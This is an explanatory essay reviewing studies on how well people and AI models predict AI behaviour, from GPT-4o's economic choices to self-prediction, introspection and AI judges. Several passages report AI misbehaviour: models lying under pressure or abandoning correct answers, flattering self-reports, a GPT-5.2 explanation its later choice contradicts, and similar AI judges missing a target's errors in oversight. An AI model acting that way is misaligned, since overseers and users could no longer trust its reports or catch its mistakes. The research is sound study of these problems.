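Even a large and reliable difference between the groups would not have been the kind of difference in cognitive architecture that separates a person from a chatbot. Autistic and non-autistic people differ on average in how they converse, what they attend to and how strongly they react to sound or touch, and individuals vary widely within both groups. But they have the same kinds of memory, can learn the same languages from the same sort of childhood, and feel fear, anger and joy. Someone who treats every lifelong difference in attention as architectural could disagree. But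 by that definition, many pairs of non-autistic people would also have different architectures, and everyday experience would already show that people can predict each other despite such differences.

### Similarity, familiarity, culture and motivation

Studies of projection support a narrow version of the claim that people predict those who resemble them more accurately. People who share the target's attitudes do better because they would have guessed their own attitudes whoever the target was. But these people resemble the target in what they think and want, not in their cognitive architecture, and a predictor can use records instead of this resemblance, as the decision trees in Park's study did.

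Familiarity doesn't explain all of the advantage either. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite Hoch's finding that predictions correlated with real attitudes at 0.51 for spouses and only 0.08 for the average consumer. They also cite another team's finding of 0.57 for couples and 0.44 for college roommates. These figures suggest that people predict those close to them better than they predict strangers. Yet the couples who had known each other for 41 years did worse than those who had known each other for two, so time together isn't the most important factor. Knowledge of the target helps only if the observer keeps it up to date and uses it when it conflicts with her own preferences.

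Much of the apparent personal likeness between partners may come from a shared culture. In the German study, partners gave the same rating to 34.5% of the items, while men and women of similar age who weren't partners matched on 30.5%. Chance would produce about 25%, so more than half of the partners' agreement beyond chance came from things that any man and woman of that age in the study were likely to share, and that an outsider could learn. Tastes common to an age group and sex were also among the easiest for partners to predict.

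People may also predict those like them better because they care more about getting it right. The couples were most accurate about food (46%), then films (42%), then kitchen designs (33%), and they reported the most interest in food and the least in kitchens. But people who share meals also see each other eat, so the effects of interest and evidence are hard to separate. Eyal and colleagues told some participants to think especially hard about a stranger's expression, but this didn't improve their accuracy. Motivation probably helps mostly by getting people to watch and ask questions.

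Researchers could separate these influences better by giving autistic and non-autistic observers equal evidence and asking them all to predict what members of both groups will do next. But all the observers and targets would be human, so the experiment still wouldn't measure the effect of a different architecture.

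## How well do people predict AI systems?

A chatbot differs from a person far more than one person differs from another, so predicting its behaviour is a harder test for human observers. Researchers can also ask it the same question thousands of times, which lets them check predictions precisely. The observers in these experiments are ordinary people. They know much less about the models than the engineers who built them, but they decide whether to let a chatbot do things for them, such as paying their bills.

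### Betting, waiting and sharing

In January 2025, He, Shorrer and Xia gave 300 Americans nine decisions with small sums of real money at stake (*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, 2026). Participants first chose for themselves, then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot deciding on behalf of a busy human user. They could read the chatbot's instructions, and they earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though participants didn't know which model it was. The researchers had registered their design and main analyses in advance.

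| Decision | People's average choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days preferred to 150 tokens in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
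| The same, out of 300 | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 |
| The same, out of 100, if the stranger gets double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 |
| The same, out of 100, if the stranger gets half | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57.3% | 51.2% | 10.1% |
| Guess at two thirds of everyone's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. GPT-4o was more generous than people in every sharing game, but it hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns ten more tokens by defecting, whatever the other player does. An observer who had noticed its generosity might well have expected it to cooperate.

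With every problem rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the average prediction missed GPT-4o's choice by about 25 points. Assuming that GPT-4o would do exactly what the average person did would have produced a miss of about 28 points, so the participants as a group did only slightly better than that.

### Projecting people in general, and projecting oneself

He and colleagues describe the predictions with two parameters:

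predicted choice = human average + *r* × (AI's choice − human average) + *ρ* × (own choice − human average)

The first parameter, *r*, is the share of the real difference between people and the AI that observers anticipate. It is 1 if they anticipate all of it and 0 if they expect the AI to behave like the average person, so a low *r* means they are projecting typical human behaviour onto the AI. The second, *ρ*, measures how much each observer projects herself onto the AI. If it is 0, her unusual tastes don't affect her prediction.

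In the first sharing game, people gave away 27.3 tokens on average and GPT-4o gave 48.9, a difference of 21.7 before rounding. The average prediction was 4.4 tokens above the human average, about 0.20 of the actual difference (*r*). He and colleagues estimated *ρ* at 0.35, so a participant who kept everything would predict that GPT-4o gave about 22 tokens, and one who gave away 50 would predict about 40. Since both would be predicting the same number, the difference between their predictions would come from the participants, not GPT-4o.

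Across the nine problems, *r* ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 and *ρ* from 0.15 to 0.49. Even these low values of *r* may overstate the observers' accuracy. He et al. calculated *r* from distances, ignoring direction, so they report 0.15 for the first bet even though people expected the AI to bet more than they did and it bet far less.

Participants might have remembered their own choices and repeated them as predictions. To check this, He and colleagues asked for a tenth prediction, about sharing 200 tokens, a choice participants had not faced themselves. Those who had given more in the other sharing games predicted a more generous AI here too, while participants' choices about bets were only weakly related to this prediction. People seem to project a general trait, such as generosity, and not just a particular answer.

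In September 2025, another 300 people made the same choices and then predicted what other participants would choose. They projected their own choices onto other people about as much as the first group had onto the AI. On average, *ρ* for predictions about the AI was 0.87 times its value for predictions about people. But the second group's predictions were far more accurate, off by only about 2 points on the same 0–100 scale. For example, they predicted a cooperation rate of 56.3% in the prisoner's dilemma, and the actual rate was 55.3%.

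This is a large advantage for similar observers, but it may not reflect any insight into other people. Someone who bases predictions on what people usually do will predict people well and GPT-4o badly. The two groups also erred in the same direction. In all four sharing games, those predicting other people expected them to be slightly more generous than they were, by about as much as the first group had raised their predictions for the AI. The first group's apparent slight insight into GPT-4o in those games may therefore be a general tendency to overestimate others' generosity. The groups also differed in age and other ways, so He and colleagues don't emphasise the difference in accuracy.

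People who used AI at least two days a week had almost the same average error as everyone else, and paying subscribers were no more accurate. Neither group projected themselves significantly less. The 11% of participants who copied text from the web page had errors about 15% lower, perhaps because some of them had pasted the question into a chatbot.

The participants also had to predict "an AI chatbot" without knowing which one, and chatbots can behave very differently. He et al. gave the same problems to three other models. In the first sharing game, GPT-4o-mini gave away 31 tokens, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave none. Their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma were 93%, 0% and 50%. The participants' average prediction was closer to the AI's choice than to the human average in 5 of the 27 comparisons with these models, probably by chance. Even someone who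 understood AI well in general could not have predicted all four models with a single answer.

Mistakes of this kind could lead people to delegate too much. He and colleagues show mathematically that improving an AI can leave such users worse off. Suppose a user has a rule of thumb that is typically off by 10 tokens, and working out the best choice herself would take a lot of time. An AI is off by 55, but with an *r* of 0.2 she expects only a fifth of that error, or 11, so she keeps to her rule. Developers then improve the AI until it is off by 45. She now expects an error of 9, so she lets the AI decide and ends up off by 45 instead of 10.

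### Generalising from one answer to another

Unlike those problems, many of the questions people ask chatbots have a correct answer. A user who has seen a model answer one question correctly must judge which others it can answer. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule people use for this the human generalisation function. In their survey, people estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks used to test AI.

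For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, but a small language model, BERT, could learn to predict which pairs would change them. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, it correctly distinguished them about 81% of the time. It predicted that wrong answers would change people's estimates more often than right ones.

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's estimates of what people would believe to score eight language models. A model scored well if people would expect it to succeed where it did succeed and fail where it failed. When both kinds of mistake counted equally, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.57. They also scored the models for a cautious user who relies on a model only when she is at least 99% sure it is right, by giving wrong answers 99 times the weight of right ones. On that measure GPT-4 came last, at 0.379, and the much smaller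 Alpaca came first, at 0.392.

They use two imaginary models to explain how this can happen. One can do only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students normally learn first. A user may correctly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic, use it only for that, and get no wrong answers. If she sees the second solve a hard calculus problem, she may trust it with all three subjects. If she asks equal numbers of questions in each, a third of its answers will be wrong, even though it is at least as good as the first model on every question. Real models have similar gaps. Llama-2 70B answered a question about consumer spending correctly but then got a basic sum wrong, although seeing the first answer had made people more confident that it would get the sum right.

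The reversal is small, however. With such unequal weights, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. The figures imply that people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, against about 61% for Alpaca. The figures also rely on BERT's estimates of what people believe after seeing one answer, whereas regular users see many. The result is better evidence that people misjudge where models fail than that stronger models are more dangerous in practice.

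### What people find hard

One reason for these misjudgements is that people expect AI to struggle with whatever people struggle with. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and people solved 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the others. Other participants then predicted whether ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would solve a given problem. When the share of people who failed a problem was ten percentage points higher, the predicted chance of success was 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. Participants evidently knew that ChatGPT was different, but they adjusted their predictions only about half as much as they should have.

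They also drew the wrong conclusions from ChatGPT's mistakes. If it failed an easy problem, they lowered their expectations more than if it failed a hard one. This is sensible with a person, since someone who can't add probably can't do algebra either. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

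Projection can also put people off a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives advice on raising children. All the answers were equally useless, but some were closer to what a confused human might say. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice about where to install one is as useless as advice about the best brand of baby food, but the baby food answer seems much stranger. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Yet Dewey was highly accurate overall, so the strangeness of its mistakes was a poor guide to how often it made them.

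Developers have since replaced all the models in these experiments, and the results may not carry over. When a model solves nearly every school problem, people have few chances to misjudge which ones it will fail. Newer models may also make choices closer to what people expect, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They think self-projection is more likely to persist, because people with different tastes will make different predictions about the same model however good it is. A later study, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), reports a related mistake: people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks, such as naming the colour made by mixing black and white. However, it tests predictions of how much the AI helps, not of what it will do.

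### Images made to fool machines

People may do better when an AI system's errors come from something people can see. Researchers can create patterns that look meaningless but an image-recognition network confidently labels as familiar objects, such as a bagel or an armadillo. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labelled such images and asked them to guess its answers. In the first experiment, people saw 48 images, each with the machine's label and a label taken at random from another image. They chose the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across eight experiments with several kinds of image, between 81% and 98% of participants did better than chance.

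These percentages count how many people beat chance, and they can be high even if nobody beats it by much. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) re-analysed the data to measure how often people agreed with the machine. In the experiment where people chose among all 48 labels, anyone who matched the machine on at least two of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it. By that measure, about 88% of participants agreed, but about 45% would have done so by guessing at random. The average participant matched the machine on only about five images.

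Dujmović and colleagues then ran a new experiment with ten of the images and four labels for each. The wrong labels were random for some participants, while for others they named things that shared an obvious feature with the image. For instance, the network had labelled a picture of a glowing orange curve as a volcano, so the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for skill, which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

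| Labels to choose from | Agreement by chance | Average agreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label and a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 0.48 |
| Machine's first and second choices | 50% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| All 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.1% | 0.08 |
| Machine's label and three random ones | 25% | 49.8% | 0.33 |
| Machine's label and three with similar features | 25% | 28.5% | 0.05 |

People can therefore often rule out labels that look nothing like the image, but they can rarely tell which of several plausible labels the network gave. Their success also depended heavily on which images they saw. When Dujmović and colleagues switched to the least recognisable adversarial images that the network had given the same labels, people's agreement with the network fell below chance.

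One of Zhou and Firestone's experiments suggests how people made their guesses. Some participants saw the same images and the same 48 labels, but were asked "What is this?" with no mention of a machine. Their answers matched the machine's labels on 10.0% of the images, almost exactly as often as the guesses of participants who were trying to think like a machine. So guessing the machine's labels was another case of projection, which succeeds where the network relies on features that people also notice. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) provides further evidence that people and networks share some sensitivities, though people can be influenced by an image without knowing how a machine will label it.

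### A different architecture, too little feedback, or a wrong default

The poor predictions about GPT-4o could have at least three causes. Its architecture may be too different for people to model. People may have had too little feedback to learn how it behaves. Or they may start by wrongly assuming that a chatbot that writes like a person will also make choices like one.

A different architecture can't be the whole explanation, because the four models that He and colleagues tested are all large language models but made very different choices. An observer with the same general design as GPT-4o would still have needed to know how that particular model behaved. Participants received no feedback during the experiment. Regular users did no better, but someone who mainly asks a chatbot to draft emails doesn't learn how much money it would give a stranger. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue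 in the title of their paper, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, that researchers have paid too little attention to how people learn when they work with AI.

Dreyfuss and Raux have the most direct evidence on feedback and defaults. They divided mathematics problems into an easy set, where people succeeded 78% of the time, and a hard set, where people succeeded 23% of the time. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to a person or the AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose a person or the AI for ten more problems of each type. The best plan was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants chose this plan and 34% used the AI for everything. When Dreyfuss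 and Raux presented the AI as a "black box", 73% chose the best plan and 15% used the AI for everything.

The feedback was the same in both versions, so the presentation must have made the difference, which suggests that people started with a wrong default assumption. But each group had fewer than 60 people. Most people also found the best plan even with the humanlike AI, so the default seems to slow learning more than prevent it. The experiment also can't show whether people would have learned faster about a human with equally odd abilities.

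To find out, researchers could match each AI system with people who behave just as unusually. The participants in He and colleagues' study varied widely, so a large enough sample should include some whose choices resemble GPT-4o's on a first set of problems. Observers would predict the choices of either GPT-4o or one of these people. Half the observers would see the target's actual choice after each prediction, and all would then predict choices on new kinds of problem. The researchers could also tell only some observers whether their target was a person or a machine.

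If the errors come from a wrong default assumption, observers without feedback should be as wrong about the unusual people as about the chatbot, and telling them what the target typically chooses should remove most of the error. If the errors come from lack of feedback, they should shrink with practice, by similar amounts for both kinds of target. If they come from a difference in architecture, observers should still be better at predicting the people's choices on new problems after equal practice. That gap could also arise because the chatbot's choices are less regular, so the researchers should give the same records to a statistical program. If the program predicted both targets equally well and human observers didn't, likeness would be the best remaining explanation, although the observers would share a culture and an upbringing with the human targets as well as a kind of brain.

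## Does an AI model predict itself better than another model can?

Nobody can copy a person, so studies of human observers always compare people who also differ in upbringing, knowledge and motivation. With AI models, researchers can use the same weights for observer and target, or choose another company's model as the observer. They can train both observers on the same examples of the target's behaviour, then swap the roles so that each model takes a turn as the target. Language models therefore offer the best-controlled available test of the advantage claim, that similarity to the target improves prediction when observers have the same evidence.

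Self-prediction is a model forecasting its own behaviour, and cross-prediction is a different model forecasting that behaviour from the same evidence. If self-prediction is more accurate, the model may have privileged access, meaning it can use information about its own states that an outside observer with the same evidence can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. People know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to look for signs.

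Two language models often have similar general designs, so these tests mainly compare an observer that shares the target's weights with one that doesn't. An exact copy is also as similar to the target as a model can be, so an advantage for the copy doesn't show that a partly similar model would have some of that advantage.

### Two models, the same facts

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for later experiments. Its questions describe a prompt and ask about some property of the answer the model would give. For example, a model may have to name the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions ask whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money. The model had to predict without first writing out any reasoning,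 and Binder and colleagues checked each prediction by giving it the prompt in a separate conversation.

They trained each model on 30,000 examples about its own behaviour, drawn from six sets of prompts, and tested it on six other sets. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Before training, it barely beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer, so its skill by the earlier formula rose from almost zero to about 0.25.

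Binder and colleagues then trained a second model, M2, on the same facts about the first model, M1. In one experiment, M1 was a Llama 70B trained on facts about itself, and M2 was a GPT-4o trained on the same number and mix of examples about M1. They also ran the experiment with the models' roles swapped.

| Observer | Accuracy in predicting Llama 70B | Accuracy in predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
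| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Llama predicted itself about 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-4o, in turn, predicted itself about 13 points better than Llama did. If general ability explained these results, the same model would have predicted better in both cases. More training did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

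GPT-4o had no access to the data on which Meta originally trained Llama, so the two models did not have exactly the same evidence. Binder and colleagues assume that thousands of examples of Llama's behaviour are a fair substitute.

### Answering the question to predict the answer

Binder and colleagues propose self-simulation as the explanation. The network would first work out what it would write, "Fuji", and its later layers would then pick out the second letter. Simulation theorists think people predict one another in a similar way, except that people have to pretend to hold the other person's beliefs and can get those beliefs wrong.

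Training may have taught the model a procedure for predicting its own behaviour that works on any new prompt. A different model would have to learn from examples what the first would write on every possible subject, which may be why further examples stopped helping GPT-4o.

The models' uncertainty fits this explanation. Suppose a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then predict a 70% probability that the second letter is "a". Binder and colleagues trained the models only on their most likely answers, which don't show how likely the other answers are. Even so, in one task self-prediction training cut the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-prediction training cut it only to 21.3.

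If a model predicts itself by self-simulation, its predictions should also change when its behaviour does. Binder and colleagues altered GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but gave it no examples of predictions about its new behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. A later paper, *Introspective Coupling* (2026), reports a limit to this in a model trained to explain its behaviour while that behaviour was changing. When at least 70% of the training examples agreed with the model's current behaviour, its explanations fitted that behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60% or below, they fitted neither well.

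The failures in Binder's study also make sense if the models were simulating themselves. Models couldn't beat the baseline at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a reply. Running the network once produces one token, so a model can work out a single word in that run but probably not a whole story. Training on these questions didn't consistently improve the models on tests of self-knowledge that were less like the training questions, or help them coordinate with copies of themselves.

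Binder and colleagues didn't look inside the models for the mechanism, so self-simulation remains a hypothesis. A model could also simulate itself without being aware of anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes results like Binder's to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, and argues that they don't demonstrate explicit awareness of its own processing.

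### Whether a close relative does as well

The claim is that observers similar to a model have an advantage in predicting it, so the model's relatives test the claim more directly than the model itself does. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) took patterns of activity from inside Llama 3.1 8B and trained several models to describe the kind of text that activates each pattern, such as the names of cities. The first column scores the models' descriptions of new patterns against reference descriptions. The second shows how well their descriptions of a different kind of internal activity, which they had not been trained on, predicted where that activity would occur. Both scores are out of 100.

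| Observer | Patterns like those in training | Another kind of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, much larger | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after extra preparation | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known pattern | 58.5 | 38.9 |

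The target's predecessor did about as well as the target, so an observer doesn't have to be an exact copy to benefit. However, the observers received each pattern as raw numbers in Llama 3.1 8B's internal format. The larger Llama uses longer lists of numbers, so it needed a converter. When Li and colleagues prepared the converter in advance to match the two formats, the larger model's scores rose sharply (sixth row). Much of its handicap had therefore come from the mismatch in format rather than from a weaker ability to interpret the patterns.

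In another task, which used only text, they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint at a random option, such as "Hint: A", and trained observer models to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer, and to what. After training, a copy of Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time, up from 8.9% before training, and Llama 3.1 8B was right 58.1% of the time. The copy of Qwen could do this task by answering the question without the hint, whereas Llama would have to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong.

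In a third task, Li and colleagues replaced part of Qwen's internal activity on a phrase such as "Paris is the capital of" with its activity on "Rome is the capital of". Observers had to predict how the next word would change. Qwen was exactly right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%.

### Explanations that help someone else predict

If a model has privileged access, its explanations of its decisions might pass on some of that information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Other models then predicted its judgement of a second patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers scored the explanation by the share of the predictors' errors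 that it removed. This is the earlier formula for skill, with the predictors' accuracy without the explanation as the baseline. The models' explanations of their own decisions removed 11% to 37% of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3, that had given the same answer. In the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations removed 35.9% of errors, while the replacements removed 31.7%. The models' own explanations removed more errors in all five families compared, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, even when the outside model was stronger.

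The advantage is consistent but small, since other models' explanations gave about nine tenths of the benefit. Some of the advantage may come from the reasoning that many of these models write out before they answer, which another model explaining the answer can't see. Google's Gemma 3 models don't write out reasoning first, and their advantage was the smallest of the five, though still statistically significant.

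Between 5% and 15% of the models' own explanations led all the predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car run straight into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it contradicted that explanation by swerving into the men.

### Where the advantage disappears

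Binder and colleagues found one task in which a model had no advantage in predicting itself. They trained Llama 70B and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would change its answer under pressure, such as a user asking "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, against a baseline of 50%.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested predictions of a much wider range of behaviour. They looked for odd replies in real conversations with chatbots and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, when Gemma described a short piece of code, it got the range of the code's output wrong in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed two quantities in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Observers saw the original conversation and had to predict whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour.

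Karvonen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B as targets. For each, they trained the target and one other model on the same 23,944 examples to predict the target's behaviour. Neither target predicted itself better than the other model did. Anthropic's much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 predicted both targets at least about as well, without any training on them.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked models to report their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Four models wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then said whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said it was high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one, regardless of the real setting. In a second test, models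 judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models', and no better than chance.

Song and colleagues argue that a correct report counts as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly say that she has a fever, but so can anyone else who reads it. They cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged access. By their standard, though, it is evidence only if the outsider can't run the target model. Anyone who can run Llama could give it the prompt and read off the second letter, using about as much computation as asking it to predict that letter.

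People often want to know how a model tends to behave rather than what it will say next. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict how often they would show nine kinds of behaviour, including lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. The models made these predictions for different situations, such as questions on different school subjects. When they had only a description of the situations, their predictions correlated at 0.04 with their actual behaviour. Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general", their answers predicted their own behaviour about as well, with a correlation of 0.28.

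A model's predictions about itself correlated only slightly better (by 0.02) with its own behaviour than with other models' behaviour. An outside model that read a target's record predicted the target better (0.28) than the target predicted itself from the same record (0.19). Asking a model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering. Larger, more recent models did no better at distinguishing their own tendencies from those of AI models in general.

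### Why the results disagree

The table shows how far self-prediction was ahead in each test. The units differ, so the sizes aren't directly comparable.

| Study | What the observer predicted or explained | Trained for the task? | Advantage of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short answer | Yes | 13 to 17 points |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether pressure changes an answer | Yes | −2 points |
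| Li and colleagues | The effect of removing a hint | Yes | 25 points |
| Li and colleagues | The effect of altering internal activity | Yes | 10 points |
| Mayne and colleagues | Reasons for a decision, to help another predictor | No | 2 to 4 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit changes a behaviour | Yes | None |
| Song and colleagues | Its temperature setting | No | None |
| Blandfort and Pawar | How often it does something | No | 0.02 in correlation |

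Training doesn't explain the pattern, because Karvonen and colleagues trained their models and found no advantage, while Mayne and colleagues found a small one without training. What the model being predicted can work out inside its network seems to matter more. The network calculates word probabilities without using the temperature setting, which belongs to the software that then picks the words. The model can detect the setting only from the text it has produced, which an outsider can read too. Song's temperature result is therefore weak evidence about tasks that a model could do by simulating itself.

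A tendency is also hard to find inside the network. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a single answer is already present in the calculation that produces it, so training can teach the model to report on it. But a tendency, such as how often a model gives in to pressure across hundreds of conversations, isn't present in any one calculation. When they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models learned to predict the recorded behaviour. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as they had been before training. Karvonen's task has a similar difficulty, since most of the behaviours appear in long replies, which a model couldn't simulate in one step.

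Binder's observers saw only the prompt, while Karvonen's saw the target's full reply, which may already have revealed most of what privileged access would have added.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why they disagree with Li. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that a model facing such varied behaviour first has to learn how the target generally behaves, so any advantage from privileged access would appear only after more training. Li's results don't obviously support the second suggestion. In Li's task of describing patterns of activity, being the target helped most when training data was scarce. With 0.8% of the data, Llama 3.1 8B, the target, reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen reached only 35%.

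None of this explains why Li and colleagues found a large advantage with hints, while Binder and colleagues found none with similar kinds of pressure. Both tasks can involve short answers. Li's observers also had to name the new answer, but Qwen did much better even at predicting whether the answer would change. The two teams used different pairs of models, so the advantage may depend on the pair. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

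The results support the claim that a model predicts itself better than other models can when the answers are short and it could work them out by simulating itself. They don't support the claim that prediction requires shared cognitive architecture, because other models often scored well above the baseline and, in several tasks, did as well as the model predicting itself.

### Sharing the target's mistakes

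Developers increasingly use one AI model to mark another's work, and a judge may do this worse when it resembles the target. To study this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how alike models are in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Counting how often two models are both right or both wrong makes accurate models look similar even if their mistakes are unrelated. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time will match on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). An existing measure corrects for this with the formula for skill, using the observed agreement as the accuracy and the agreement expected by chance as the baseline. If the two models match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for the probability each model gives to each possible answer, and to count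 two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without a list of correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher marks. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For instance, the largest Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama's. When the same two models answered the questions in multiple-choice form, the Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%.

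Predicting an answer is different from agreeing with it, but an observer that uses its own answer for both will confuse the two. In a hypothetical example, a target answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Two judges also get 70 right each, but one usually makes the same mistakes as the target and the other usually makes different ones. Each judge predicts that the target will give the judge's own answer, and marks the target's answer correct if the two match.

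| | Similar judge | Dissimilar judge |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the target's right answers | 65 | 50 |
| Matches the target's wrong answers | 20 | 5 |
| Correct predictions of the target's answer | 85 | 55 |
| Answers marked correct (70 are) | 85 | 55 |
| Mistakes caught, out of 30 | 10 | 25 |

The similar judge predicts the target far better than the dissimilar one but catches far fewer of its mistakes. The dissimilar judge catches most of them but also wrongly rejects 20 good answers. A judge could avoid the problem by predicting what the target will say and separately assessing whether it is true. For example, someone who knows a friend always gets the time of the last train wrong can predict her answer without believing it.

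Goel and colleagues measured marking, not prediction, so their results don't show that similar models predict one another better. Their measure of similarity is also based on answers, and two models could give similar answers for different internal reasons. Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of popular models become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, it will get harder to find a judge that is good enough to mark a strong model's work and different enough to notice its errors.

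## Does training on human data make an AI system's mind like ours?

Leading language models are making increasingly similar mistakes, and they learn from much the same text. People wrote most of that text, so training might also make a model's mind more like a human one. If it did, someone who gave a chatbot access to her bank account could predict its behaviour as she predicts her friends', by asking what she would do in its place. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that learning to predict people doesn't make a system resemble them.

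### The actress in the bar

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an excellent actress who learns to predict all the drunks in one bar. She has to know each of them individually, not just play a typical drunk, just as a language model predicts each word from everything that particular writer has said so far. Nobody would expect this to make her drunk, and she will still be sober if she later acts out her predictions.

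They then suppose that someone keeps adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, much as gradient descent adjusts a network's weights. An adjustment that made her drunk would make her thinking sloppy. She might forget whether she was predicting Alice or Carol, her predictions would get worse, and whoever was adjusting her brain would learn not to make her drunk. For the same reason, they argue, a model that learns to continue people's accounts of psychedelic trips shouldn't itself start thinking as if it were on drugs.

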